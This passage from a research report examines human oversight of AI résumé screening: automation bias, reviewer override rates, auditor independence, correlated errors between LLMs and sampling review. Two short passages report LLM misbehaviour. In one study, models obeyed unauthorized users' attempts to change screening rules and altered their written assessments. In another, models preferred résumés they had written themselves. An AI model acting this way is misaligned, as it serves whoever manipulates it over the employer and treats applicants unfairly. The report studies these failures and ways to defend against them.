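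Because the four main candidates were equally qualified, nobody made a worse choice by following the advice. A person with four minutes and no strong preference may reasonably let a recommendation break the tie, and the resulting bias is visible only across many decisions. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers reproduce a model's bias when candidates are similarly qualified, but it does not show how often they would overrule a model that had misread a qualified applicant's résumé.

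### Recruiters with better and worse tools

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job and told them to judge only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so he could check every decision. The recruiters worked either without a tool or with one that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. The 75% and 85% tools were prediction algorithms that predate today's LLMs. The most accurate tool just passed on the known right answers.

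The conditions were favourable because recruiters knew how accurate their tool was, received feedback while practising with it on eight applications, and could earn up to $20 extra for accurate decisions. The table shows the results for the 32 applications after the practice rounds, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| Accuracy of the tool | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' decisions that were right | Time per application |
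|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

The paper is known for finding that recruiters did better with the 75% tool than with the 85% tool. The gap in plain accuracy is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p is about 0.5). The difference reaches borderline significance (p is about 0.05) only on a ten-point scale that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence. There is much stronger evidence that recruiters paid more attention with the 75% tool, spending about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool.

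Dell'Acqua explains the difference with a simple model. Checking an application takes effort C, on a scale where a right decision is worth 1. After seeing the tool's signal, the recruiter estimates the probability that the candidate is good, and checking is worthwhile only if that probability lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, a recruiter who is 95% sure will not check, and will be wrong once in 20 such cases. A more accurate tool leaves fewer cases in the doubtful range, so the recruiter checks less often and misses more of the tool's remaining mistakes. The model assumes that a recruiter who checks is always right. The real recruiters were right only 72% of the time without a tool, so checking is less valuable than the model implies.

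Inattention can't explain all of the recruiters' mistakes. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time, 11 percentage points more often than the recruiters were. They rejected about a quarter of its recommendations, although only 15% were wrong, and they rejected more good recommendations than bad ones. Recruiters with the nearly perfect tool rejected about 15% of its recommendations, almost always mistakenly. Recruiters with more human resources experience did better than others with the 75% tool but worse with the two more accurate ones, apparently because they relied more on their own judgment.

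The recruiters had limited information about each candidate, as the job advertisement had warned them. A reviewer with a full résumé and knowledge of the job may do better. But many reviewers in ordinary hiring also spend about 20 seconds on a file, and few learn whether they were right.

### Ability to judge and willingness to override

An override rate reflects both a reviewer's ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones and how much doubt they need before overriding the system. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, treats the two separately. A reviewer may be good at spotting wrong recommendations but reluctant to override them, or may override readily while spotting errors no better than chance.

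Suppose a screening system makes 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of the wrong ones but also overturns 5% of the 1,900 right ones, adding 95 errors. With the 40 mistakes the reviewer missed, the total rises from 100 to 135.

The usual measure of ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overturns, F is the share of right ones they overturn, and z converts each share into a distance on the normal curve. Here H is 0.60 and F is 0.05, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. In the next table, the other reviewers who ever override have the same ability and differ only in how willing they are to override.

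| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overturned (of 100) | Right recommendations overturned (of 1,900) | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| More reluctant | 33 | 19 | 86 |
| As in the example | 60 | 95 | 135 |
| More eager | 85 | 380 | 395 |

The reluctant reviewer does best, although they miss two thirds of the system's mistakes. When the system makes 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, a reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if H, the share of wrong recommendations they correct, is more than 19 times F, the share of right ones they spoil. In the example, H is only 12 times F, which shows that human review can add errors when the system is good. Review helps most when the system is poor. If 600 of the 2,000 recommendations were wrong, the same reviewer would correct 360 and spoil 70, cutting the errors from 600 to 310.

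All errors are weighted equally in the total, but an employer doesn't have to weigh them that way. Suppose every recommendation the reviewer overturned was a rejection. The reviewer then gave 60 qualified people another chance and sent 95 unqualified people to an interview. An employer that thinks a wrongful rejection is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a wasted interview should still want this reviewer. Applicants would probably put the ratio much higher.

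Automation bias makes reviewers less willing to override the model. It can also make them less able to spot its mistakes, because someone who barely reads the file has little to judge the recommendation by. Telling reviewers to override more often affects only their willingness, and moves them towards the bottom row of the table. A good reviewer of a good system should rarely disagree with it, so a low override rate doesn't prove automation bias.

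### When managers overruled a hiring test

The best-known evidence against overriding comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), a study of 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers saw the test's recommendations but could hire someone else. The researchers measured the quality of a hire by how long the person stayed, which mattered to these firms because turnover was costly and workers spent much of their employment in paid training.

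Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Managers who appeared to overrule the test's recommendations more often than others with similar applicants hired workers who left sooner. If managers had mostly overruled the test because they knew something it missed, those who did so more often should have made better hires. The results suggest that managers often overruled the test because of bias or poor judgment.

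Unlike the experiments, this study covers real jobs with real consequences. But the harm it found came from overriding a test that predicted how long people would stay, and an employer can't assume that an LLM's fit score predicts later performance as well. If it doesn't, the same override might correct a mistake. The data also cover only the people whom the firms hired, so they can't show how many good applicants the test ruled out. Length of stay is only one measure of a good worker, and it may matter less in a research post than in a call centre. The study also didn't randomise overriding, and managers who made many exceptions may have differed from the others in other ways.

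In LLM screening, an override needs as much justification as the recommendation it replaces. An employer can't show that its oversight works merely by counting how often managers disagree with the model.

### Professionals who followed their own preferences

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from human resources and half from banking. The human-resources staff chose whom to hire from 12 pairs of applicants, and earned more if the person they hired had done more sums correctly in five minutes. Some worked alone, some with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them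 to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. They agreed with its advice in about 55% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An early account by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) described them as largely ignoring the AI. The University of Washington team found almost the opposite, but ignoring the AI did not protect applicants from discrimination. The German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overrode it to suit those preferences.

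The generic model also predicted the sums more accurately than the other model (91% compared with 85%), so people who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. In later interviews, participants said they put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the recommendations, since a reviewer who is warned that the system may discriminate still has to work out which of the 12 to reject.

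### Recruiters at work

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed records of recruiters doing their normal jobs, which the experimenters did not have. The records covered 58,765 recruiting assignments at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, the software recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could look through the list or skip it, then search the database by hand, before contacting about 20 people. The system hid names, photos and gender from the recruiters.

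The researchers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. On assignments where recruiters looked at the recommendations, automatically contacting the candidates at the top of the list would have given a ratio of 0.71. The recruiters' own picks from the list had a ratio of 0.79, which rose to 0.85 when the candidates they then found by hand were included. Recruiters who skipped the recommended list and only searched by hand reached 0.81. The ratio also rose at each stage of review, from candidates who only appeared on the recruiter's screen, to those whose CVs the recruiter opened, to those the recruiter contacted.

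These recruiters did correct part of the software's imbalance, perhaps because they could search beyond the list. A manager approving a batch of rejections usually has no other source of candidates. The study is limited evidence about mistakes because recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often according to how hard the job looked, so the assignments with and without them aren't strictly comparable. Jobindex also does not know whom the employers hired, and a more even list may still leave out the best candidates. Kaya works for Jobindex, and the recommender is a model that matches CVs to job advertisements, not an LLM that writes verdicts.

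Recruiters who use generative AI often don't check its work. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025. One used an internal AI tool for initial screening and saw no need to check whom it filtered out. Another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of candidates a bot had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the bot followed her instructions. A third gave hiring managers AI summaries of interviews and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

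When these recruiters did use their own judgment, they often relied on instinct. Several suspected that résumés matching the job too well were written by AI, and fell back on "vibe checks" or a sense of cultural fit. That makes a recruiter more willing to reject a candidate the software rates highly, but no better at judging who can do the job. The researchers also saw signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing the skills needed to evaluate applicants without AI. The sample of 22 was small and self-selected, so the study shows how unchecked use happens but not how common it is. The team recruited 19 of the interviewees by approaching 560 people on LinkedIn and found the other three through personal contacts and referrals.

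### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, made the best-known case against relying on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people cannot do what these policies expect of them and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency can defend a questionable algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

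The argument depends on what reviewers are meant to do under the rules. In hiring, that certainly includes catching the system's errors, since the EU AI Act calls for overseers who can reverse an output and Colorado's law forbids reviewers to default to it. But reviewers can also consider evidence the model never received, such as an applicant's explanation of a gap in employment, and take responsibility for a decision. Wilson and colleagues, whose results support Green, still want to keep people in the process for their flexibility, accountability and moral judgment. Reviewers who are poor at spotting errors may still do these other tasks well.

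Green's claim that people can't do the job is too strong for hiring. The recruiters at Jobindex reduced an imbalance, and recruiters with Dell'Acqua's 75% tool did slightly better than recruiters working alone. The evidence supports the weaker claim that reviewers often fail to improve on the software under the conditions researchers have tested, and that neither professional experience nor a warning reliably fixes this.

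Defenders of oversight reply that the studies mostly examine badly designed review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for planning oversight, has the designer start by specifying the task, its risks and the outcomes that matter. Its hiring example is software that scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100, where the main risk is that unfair discrimination makes applicants seem less suitable than they are. Participants in the Washington experiment received no such brief. The researchers told them that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human choices and saved time, and gave them about a minute per qualified résumé. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how a trained reviewer would perform when they know what kind of error to look for.

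The reply is weaker against the other experiments. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had practice, feedback, a bonus for accuracy and an honest statement of the tool's error rate, which is more than many employers provide. Gaudeul and colleagues told their professionals exactly which characteristics the generic AI used. Better-designed review may well achieve more, and how the work is organised matters a lot. Still, an employer that relies on this reply should be able to show that its own reviewers do better than those in the studies.

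Green's worry that human review legitimises flawed tools is plausible, but the hiring studies do not test it directly. The law gives employers a reason to include a person, because European and British rules on solely automated decisions do not apply when human involvement is meaningful. An applicant can then lose the safeguards in those rules even if the reviewer, while meeting every legal requirement, corrects none of the tool's mistakes. However, the ICO often rejected employers' claims that a manager's final selection meant the process was not solely automated, so a nominal reviewer does not always legitimise a tool. No study here shows that employers would use fewer flawed systems if the law stopped requiring human review.

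Green proposes instead that before an organisation uses the tool, it should have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the rules assume. An employer could begin by giving its reviewers past applications whose right outcome it knows, some with deliberately wrong recommendations, and counting the errors they correct and the errors they add.

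## Who should check the system's outputs?

Checking the system's outputs involves four jobs that call for different people: judging individual applicants, approving exceptions to the criteria, judging whether the system as a whole works, and hearing appeals from rejected applicants. A recruiter who reads every file carefully may not notice that the system turns away most career changers, and a statistician who finds that pattern may be unable to tell whether a particular career changer could do the job.

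| Job | What the checker must know | What they must see | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an applicant | What the work involves and how people describe it | The application itself, before the rejection goes out | Move the applicant up or down |
| Approving an exception | Why the criterion exists and who else falls just short of it | The request, the file and earlier exceptions | Grant or refuse the waiver |
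| Judging the whole system | Testing, statistics and employment law | Results for all applicants, with settings and model versions | Have the system changed or stopped |
| Hearing a challenge | The job and the system's limits | The file, the output and the applicant's own account | Reopen the decision while the job is still available |

An employer that sends a challenge back to the person who made the decision is asking them to find their own mistake. The Colorado General Assembly's act allows this, because the employer designates the reviewer and its definition of meaningful human review does not require someone different.

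### What each possible checker can see

| Checker | Can see | Usually cannot see | Conflict of interest | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Applications and scores | How the model works, how hires turn out | Often has a target for hiring speed | Individual applicants |
| Hiring manager | What the job demands, how earlier hires did | Most rejected applicants | Wants the post filled, may favour a familiar type | Individual applicants |
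| Occupational psychologist (an expert in job selection) | Whether the criteria and scores relate to the work | What reviewers do each day | May have designed the criteria | The whole system |
| Legal or compliance staff | Legal duties and complaints | Whether an applicant can do the job | Protects the employer, may prefer not to record a fault | Exceptions, the handling of challenges |
| Internal audit | Records from every department | What the vendor withholds | Depends on the employer for pay | The whole system |
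| Vendor | The software, results across its customers | What employers do with the scores | Wants to keep selling the product | Supplying evidence, fixing faults |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the client opens up | Whatever the client or vendor holds back | Wants the next contract | The whole system |
| Worker representatives | Complaints from their members | Scores, rules and most files | May put current staff before outside applicants | Supporting challenges |
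| Regulator | Anything it has the power to demand, at many employers | Most individual cases | None in the vacancy, but may avoid costly cases | The system across employers |

The psychologist is often the most expert person on this list, but someone else still has to read the applications, because the ICO treats specialists who configure a tool the same way it treats managers who only set the criteria.

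Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe a similar situation, drawing on the research literature and three laws. Software that extracts text from résumés may work fairly on its own, yet contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking model and cutoff. They argue that even if everyone cooperated, no single party could see enough to audit the combined system. This seems too strong, because an auditor can submit test applications and record which ones pass without understanding each component. Finding which component caused a fault is much harder and requires the vendor's help.

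### Why the person who set up the system needs a second checker

Suppose the recruiter who wrote the criteria for the vacancy with 2,000 applicants made five years' experience essential. When she checks the rejections, rejecting an applicant with four excellent years will look correct to her, because the mistake is in her own assumption. A colleague might ask why the fifth year matters. The recruiter should still help with the checks, since she knows the settings best and will have to correct them.

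A recruiter with a speed target has a reason to avoid checking the applications the system rejected. Reading 50 of them at five minutes each takes just over four hours, and each qualified applicant she finds adds an interview. Both make her figures worse, while a wrongful rejection doesn't affect them because nobody hears of it. The employer can give the check to someone without a speed target, or exclude the time spent on it from the recruiter's figures.

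A firm with 15 staff has no psychologist or internal auditor, and the owner may choose the software, write the criteria and hold the interviews. Employing four separate checkers would cost such a firm more than the software saves. But small firms also tend to have fewer applicants. If 60 people apply, someone can read every application in five hours and use the software's ranking only to decide which to read first. If 300 apply, a colleague who had no part in the setup could, in under two hours, read 20 of the rejected applications without seeing their scores. If 5% of the rejections are wrongful, there is a 64% chance that those 20 include at least one. The firm can't test the whole system alone, so it would need the vendor's evidence or an audit paid for jointly by several customers, perhaps through a trade association.

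### Who may make an exception

A recruiter who decides that an applicant's four years of unusual work amount to the required five is interpreting the evidence, but one who waives the requirement is changing the rule for one person while everyone else with four years stays rejected. Someone who is not trying to fill the vacancy, such as a senior HR manager, should therefore decide on waivers. That person can extend a waiver to similar applicants and track how often each manager asks for one. Tracking is worthwhile because, in Hoffman, Kahn and Li's job-test study, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.

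If staff can type instructions to the model, the employer also has to control who can use them to change the screening rules. Roy and colleagues tested how four LLMs responded when users without authority tried to change these rules. With no stated permissions, the models complied about 65% of the time. Explicit permission rules cut this to about 6%, and to about 1% when the software also marked the request as coming from a user. Three of the four models still carried out every request from authorised users, so they were not refusing everyone.

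The software confirmed each user's identity, but the models received the permission rules in their written instructions, which a model can fail to follow. Roy and colleagues recommend that the software itself enforce permissions for consequential actions, although they did not test this. An employer could handle waivers outside the model, through a control in the applicant tracking system that only authorized people can use.

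The record should also show whether a requirement was waived. In all 93 comparisons in which an attempted manipulation reversed a decision, the model's written assessment also contained a new fault. In one example, the model changed a qualification from "not met" to "met". A later reviewer who relied on that assessment would believe the applicant had qualified in the ordinary way.

### How independent are auditors?

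Hiring an outside consultant does not by itself make an audit independent. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) classifies work by outside contractors as self-assessment if it lacks strong safeguards against conflicts of interest.

The best evidence that auditors' accuracy depends on who pays them comes from environmental auditing. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) cites a two-year randomised trial in which auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool distributed by the government than when the audited firm paid them. The effect may be larger or smaller in hiring. An inspector can measure pollution again, but employers rarely learn how good their rejected applicants were, so a lenient hiring auditor is less likely to be caught.

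An auditor can also give honest answers to questions that suit the client. According to Raji and colleagues, the vendor pymetrics, which assessed applicants through online games, helped frame the questions for a "cooperative audit" of its product. Its own researchers later pooled applications from all its customers and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, then analysed the company's data under an agreement that did not let the company edit or veto their work. They got a similar pooled result, but it hid disparities in particular jobs. When they examined each position separately, about 11% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

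New York City requires yearly bias audits of some hiring tools. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 44 published reports containing 116 audits by 11 auditors. Three firms produced more than half of the reports. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the paper found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The absence of published failures doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient, since an employer with a bad result may drop the tool instead of publishing the audit. The rules also let employers rely on data pooled across employers, so an employer's audit may contain little or no information about its own applicants.

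Auditors' access to data is as much of a problem as their independence. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the New York law. The interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, even though the law requires a third party with no financial stake. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. Workers had little influence on these arrangements. Among 46 public comments on the final draft of the city's rules, the researchers found seven from system developers and six from employment law firms, but labour unions and other workers' rights groups were poorly represented.

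Employers can borrow some safeguards from other industries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the companies that build the most advanced models, recommends that payment never depend on the result, that auditors disclose financial ties, and that staff wait before moving between auditor and client. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns that an accounting firm that checks both a company's finances and its algorithms might hesitate to publish a damaging report on a valuable client. An employer can avoid this problem by choosing an auditor that sells it nothing else. Before the work starts, the employer should also agree in writing with the auditor what data the auditor will receive and that the results will cover each type of job.

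### Can a second model do the checking?

A second model can read all 2,000 applications for far less than a person would cost. It is useful as a checker only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether LLMs make similar errors on a hiring task. Twenty LLMs from five companies rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The correlation was only 0.02 higher for two models from the same company, which could be due to chance, so using a second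 company's model as the checker may not help much. More accurate models had more similar errors.

Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because a mistaken rating makes all the models look wrong in the same direction. But Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors on multiple-choice questions with known answers. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

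Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how such overlap affects a panel of models. Nine LLMs from seven developers judged how two sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from or contradicted the other, on items that 100 people had also judged. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, the panel is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. Here r was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 votes. Adding more similar models could not raise the total above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected for equally accurate independent judges. The test deliberately included items on which people disagree, so unanimous models may do better on clear-cut job applications.

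Suppose 200 of the 2,000 applicants are qualified, and each of two models wrongly rejects 20 of them. If the models' errors were independent, the second model would reject about 2 of the 20 qualified applicants the first model rejected and accept the other 18. If the errors had a correlation of 0.39, it would reject about 9 of them. An employer that reads only the files on which the models disagree would miss those 9 applicants.

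Agreement between two models is weakest as evidence when both work from the same faulty material. If the software dropped a job while extracting the résumé's text, both models will undercount the candidate's experience. If a criterion is badly chosen, both will apply it. A checking model or a person can catch the missing job if given the original file.

A second model helps more when the fault is specific to the first model. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that most of the LLMs they tested preferred résumés they had written to equally good ones written by people. In simulated hiring, applicants who wrote their résumés with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The researchers weakened the preference by adding smaller models, which were worse at recognising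 their own writing, and taking a majority vote. This remedy and an instruction to ignore who wrote the résumé reduced the preference by 17% to 63%.

Disagreement between models is often more informative than agreement, since two opposite verdicts can't both be right. It can also be very common. In a study of graduate hiring in Japan, Xu and colleagues found that three LLMs gave differing verdicts on 39% of résumés. At that rate, a person would have to read 780 of the 2,000 files, which would take 65 hours. Before relying on a second model, an employer should test it as it would a human reviewer, on cases where the right decision is known, and count how many of the first model's wrongful rejections it catches.

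### Why one employer cannot see a shared mistake

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but this helps less if the next employer uses the same product. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. One reason for it, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), is that few organisations can afford to build their own systems. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that the more components systems share, the more often the same people will be rejected everywhere. LLMs make this more likely, because competing vendors can build on the same model.

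Bommasani and colleagues provide the first large-scale evidence from real hiring. The pymetrics records cover 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could affect an applicant's chances for most of a year. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If every position had independently turned away the average 42% of applicants, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. Companies also shared 42 of the models, so someone who applied to two companies using the same model could get the same score twice.

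Independent recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak applicants, so rejection everywhere doesn't prove a mistake, and the study has no measure of applicants' quality. The researchers compare their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where rejections by different companies looked independent. But those applications were designed to be about equally appealing, which removed the main reason careful recruiters would reject the same people. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the overlap in rejections comes from the shared vendor. The study also concerns games, and models that read résumés may behave differently.

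Kim and colleagues simulated the same problem with LLMs. Twenty employers with the same job description each used a randomly chosen LLM to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some of these applicants may have been plainly unsuitable, but using different models did not prevent employers from rejecting many of the same people.

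*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared ranking need not leave more people without work. After the first employer hires its top choice, the next moves down the list, so the same number of people find jobs, though probably not the same people. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better when all employers used one model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture reduces the number of people hired, but it does little for someone whom every system scores wrongly in the same way. It also assumes that employers keep moving down the list, which a fixed cutoff prevents.

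An employer sees only its own rejections. Ten employers could each test their system, find an acceptable error rate, and be unable to tell that their errors fall on the same people as the other employers' errors. The applicant knows about all ten rejections but usually not which products were involved. A vendor that serves all ten employers can link the rejections if it keeps a common identifier for each applicant, as pymetrics did, but it has little commercial reason to do so. If the employers use different vendors that build on one LLM, no vendor has the full record either.

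An outside auditor hired by one employer, however independent, is no better placed than that employer to find the pattern, because finding it requires data from many employers. Regulators do not automatically have such data. The annual workforce reports that American employers file contain only totals and cannot be used to link one person's applications. Worker representatives could do some of this work under Colorado's act, which lets a rejected applicant request the name, version and developer of the system involved. A union could collect these answers from its members and check whether the same product kept appearing, though the answers might not name the underlying LLM.

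To check more thoroughly, a regulator or researcher needs the vendor's records. Pymetrics agreed to share its records with Bommasani and colleagues, who worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory, as the EU has done for researchers who study very large online platforms.

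## How should the review of individual decisions be organised?

Even at three minutes each, reading the 1,900 rejected applications in the running example takes 95 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. According to *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022. An employer that can't spare the 95 hours has to choose which applications a person reads, and how closely.

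| Who gets a review | Reading time | Errors it finds | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,900, at 30 seconds each | 16 hours | Obvious ones, such as a résumé scored against the wrong job | Qualifications that take careful reading to recognise |
| The 200 just below the cutoff, at three minutes each | 10 hours | Close calls and chance variation in scores | Qualified people whom the model scored far too low |
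| A random sample of 300, at three minutes each | 15 hours | Errors of every kind, in proportion to how common they are | Most individual errors, because 1,600 files stay unread |
| The 5% who ask, at three minutes each | 5 hours | Errors that the applicant suspects or can explain | Errors affecting everyone who doesn't ask |

A quick review of every application reaches all applicants, but quick judgments are often wrong. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024), participants decided whether two-page résumés met the criteria for a quality manager's job at a car company. Half of the résumés did. Without any advice, participants were right 68% of the time when they had 45 seconds per résumé, 71% with 60 seconds and 73% with no limit. Each condition had different participants, so the figures are only a rough guide to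 how much extra time helps.

Suppose 38 of the 1,900 rejections are wrongful, and a hurried reviewer correctly judges 70% of the qualified applicants and 70% of the unqualified ones. The reviewer would flag about 27 of the 38 wrongful rejections, but also about 559 unqualified applicants, and someone would then have to read all 586 files carefully. There should be fewer false alarms in practice, because many real applicants are plainly unqualified.

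Reviewing applicants who score just above or below the cutoff is an efficient way to handle small changes in scores between runs, since only their outcomes are likely to be affected. This review misses an applicant who ranks 1,400th because the software dropped their best job when extracting the résumé's text. Review on request can reach that applicant, but only if they know to ask for it.

An employer could combine the band, the sample and the requests, which would take about 30 hours of reading. At least 1,305 of the 1,900 would still get no human review, and their rejections would remain solely automated. In *Algorithms in the hiring room*, a law firm's briefing on the UK rules, James and Capper (2026) warn employers that selective or ad hoc review may not give them the protection they expect. They advise having a person review all candidates at a given stage.

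### What a random sample can establish

The sample has to come from all the rejected applicants, including those who failed a yes-or-no question on the form. Software should draw it, because recruiters tend to pick interesting files. Reviewers should read the sampled files before the rejection emails go out.

Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen rejections and find no wrongful ones. If the share of all rejections that are wrongful is p, the chance of this result is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The employer can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the rejections are wrongful, or 19 of the 1,900 people. The exact limit is slightly lower, at 17 people, because the sample is a sizeable part of all the rejections.

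If 6 of the 300 sampled rejections are wrongful, the best estimate is that 2% of all rejections, or 38, are wrongful. The 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 4.3%, which is 14 to 82 people. The employer can reinstate the six applicants, but about 32 others probably remain unidentified among the 1,600 unread files. The employer can use the sample to audit the system, but applicants outside the sample get no review.

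It can still help them indirectly if the six errors have a common cause. For example, if four of the six résumés have two columns, the employer can find and rerun every two-column résumé in the pile.

Both calculations assume that the reviewers judge correctly. If a share p of rejections are wrong, and reviewers overturn a share H of those and a share F of the right ones, they will report a rate of pH + (1 − p)F. If reviewers recognise only 60% of wrongful rejections, the upper limit after a sample in which they find none rises from 19 people to about 31. Reviewers who mistake 2% of unqualified applicants for qualified ones will report about six wrongful rejections in a sample of 300 even if the system made none.

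A second person should read the files that the first reviewer flagged and some that the first reviewer did not, without being told which are which. Agreement between the two reviewers is reassuring but doesn't prove that they are right, since they may share a prejudice. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment on recruitment, reports that human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not.

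### When should the reviewer see the score?

In the experiments by Cecil and colleagues, some participants also saw advice on each résumé, which was right 75% of the time. The table shows how often participants judged applicants correctly in four of the five experiments.

| Participants and time per résumé | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 students, 45 seconds | 68% | 73% | 58% |
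| 242 human-resources employees, 45 seconds | 68% | 71% | 56% |
| 328 students, 60 seconds | 71% | 78% | 61% |
| 143 students, no limit | 73% | 77% | 62% |

Someone checking for wrongful rejections is looking for cases in which the system's advice is wrong. In those cases, the human-resources employees did 12 percentage points worse with the advice than their colleagues did without it. This is a good reason to hide the score from anyone who reads the random sample. The employer should also mix in some applications that the system scored highly, because a reviewer who knows that every file is a rejection also knows what the system advised. In ordinary decisions, however, hiding the score also deprives reviewers of the advice when it is right.

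One compromise is to have the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the score. Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, tested this in a hiring experiment with 122 people, who listened to 30 short recordings of applicants over five rounds. One group saw an automated ranking before the recordings, one saw it afterwards, and one never saw it. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or time. People who saw the ranking afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions, and their confidence in their ability to select staff grew faster. However, the ranking was always reliable and almost everyone chose well by the last two rounds, so the experiment could not show whether judging first helps people catch a system's mistakes.

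Evidence from other fields is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises research on "cognitive forcing", which interrupts automatic acceptance of a machine's answer, for example by making people commit to their own answer first. In one-off decisions, this reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three such measures failed among 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

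There is also a theoretical argument for judging first. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) models a person who chooses from an algorithm's top few items. If the person treats the algorithm's order as the truth, the pair is always less accurate than the algorithm alone, however good either of them is, because the person adds errors but no independent information. The result covers only complete deference, so a reviewer who is partly swayed may still add useful information.

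Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters at Jobindex chose most evenly between men and women when they saw the software's list first. But those recruiters then searched for additional people, whereas a reviewer of rejections has to judge the same people again. For that task, having reviewers judge applicants before seeing the software's assessment seems the better default, although no hiring experiment has yet shown that this catches more errors.

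### Do explanations, warnings and written reasons help?

Many products explain the score to help the reviewer. Cecil and colleagues tested two common designs on résumés. One coloured the words that supposedly mattered most to the AI, and the other showed a bar for each criterion, green if fully met and red if not. Neither helped people recognise wrong advice, even when they had unlimited time. With the bars, people who received wrong advice were more confident than people who received none.

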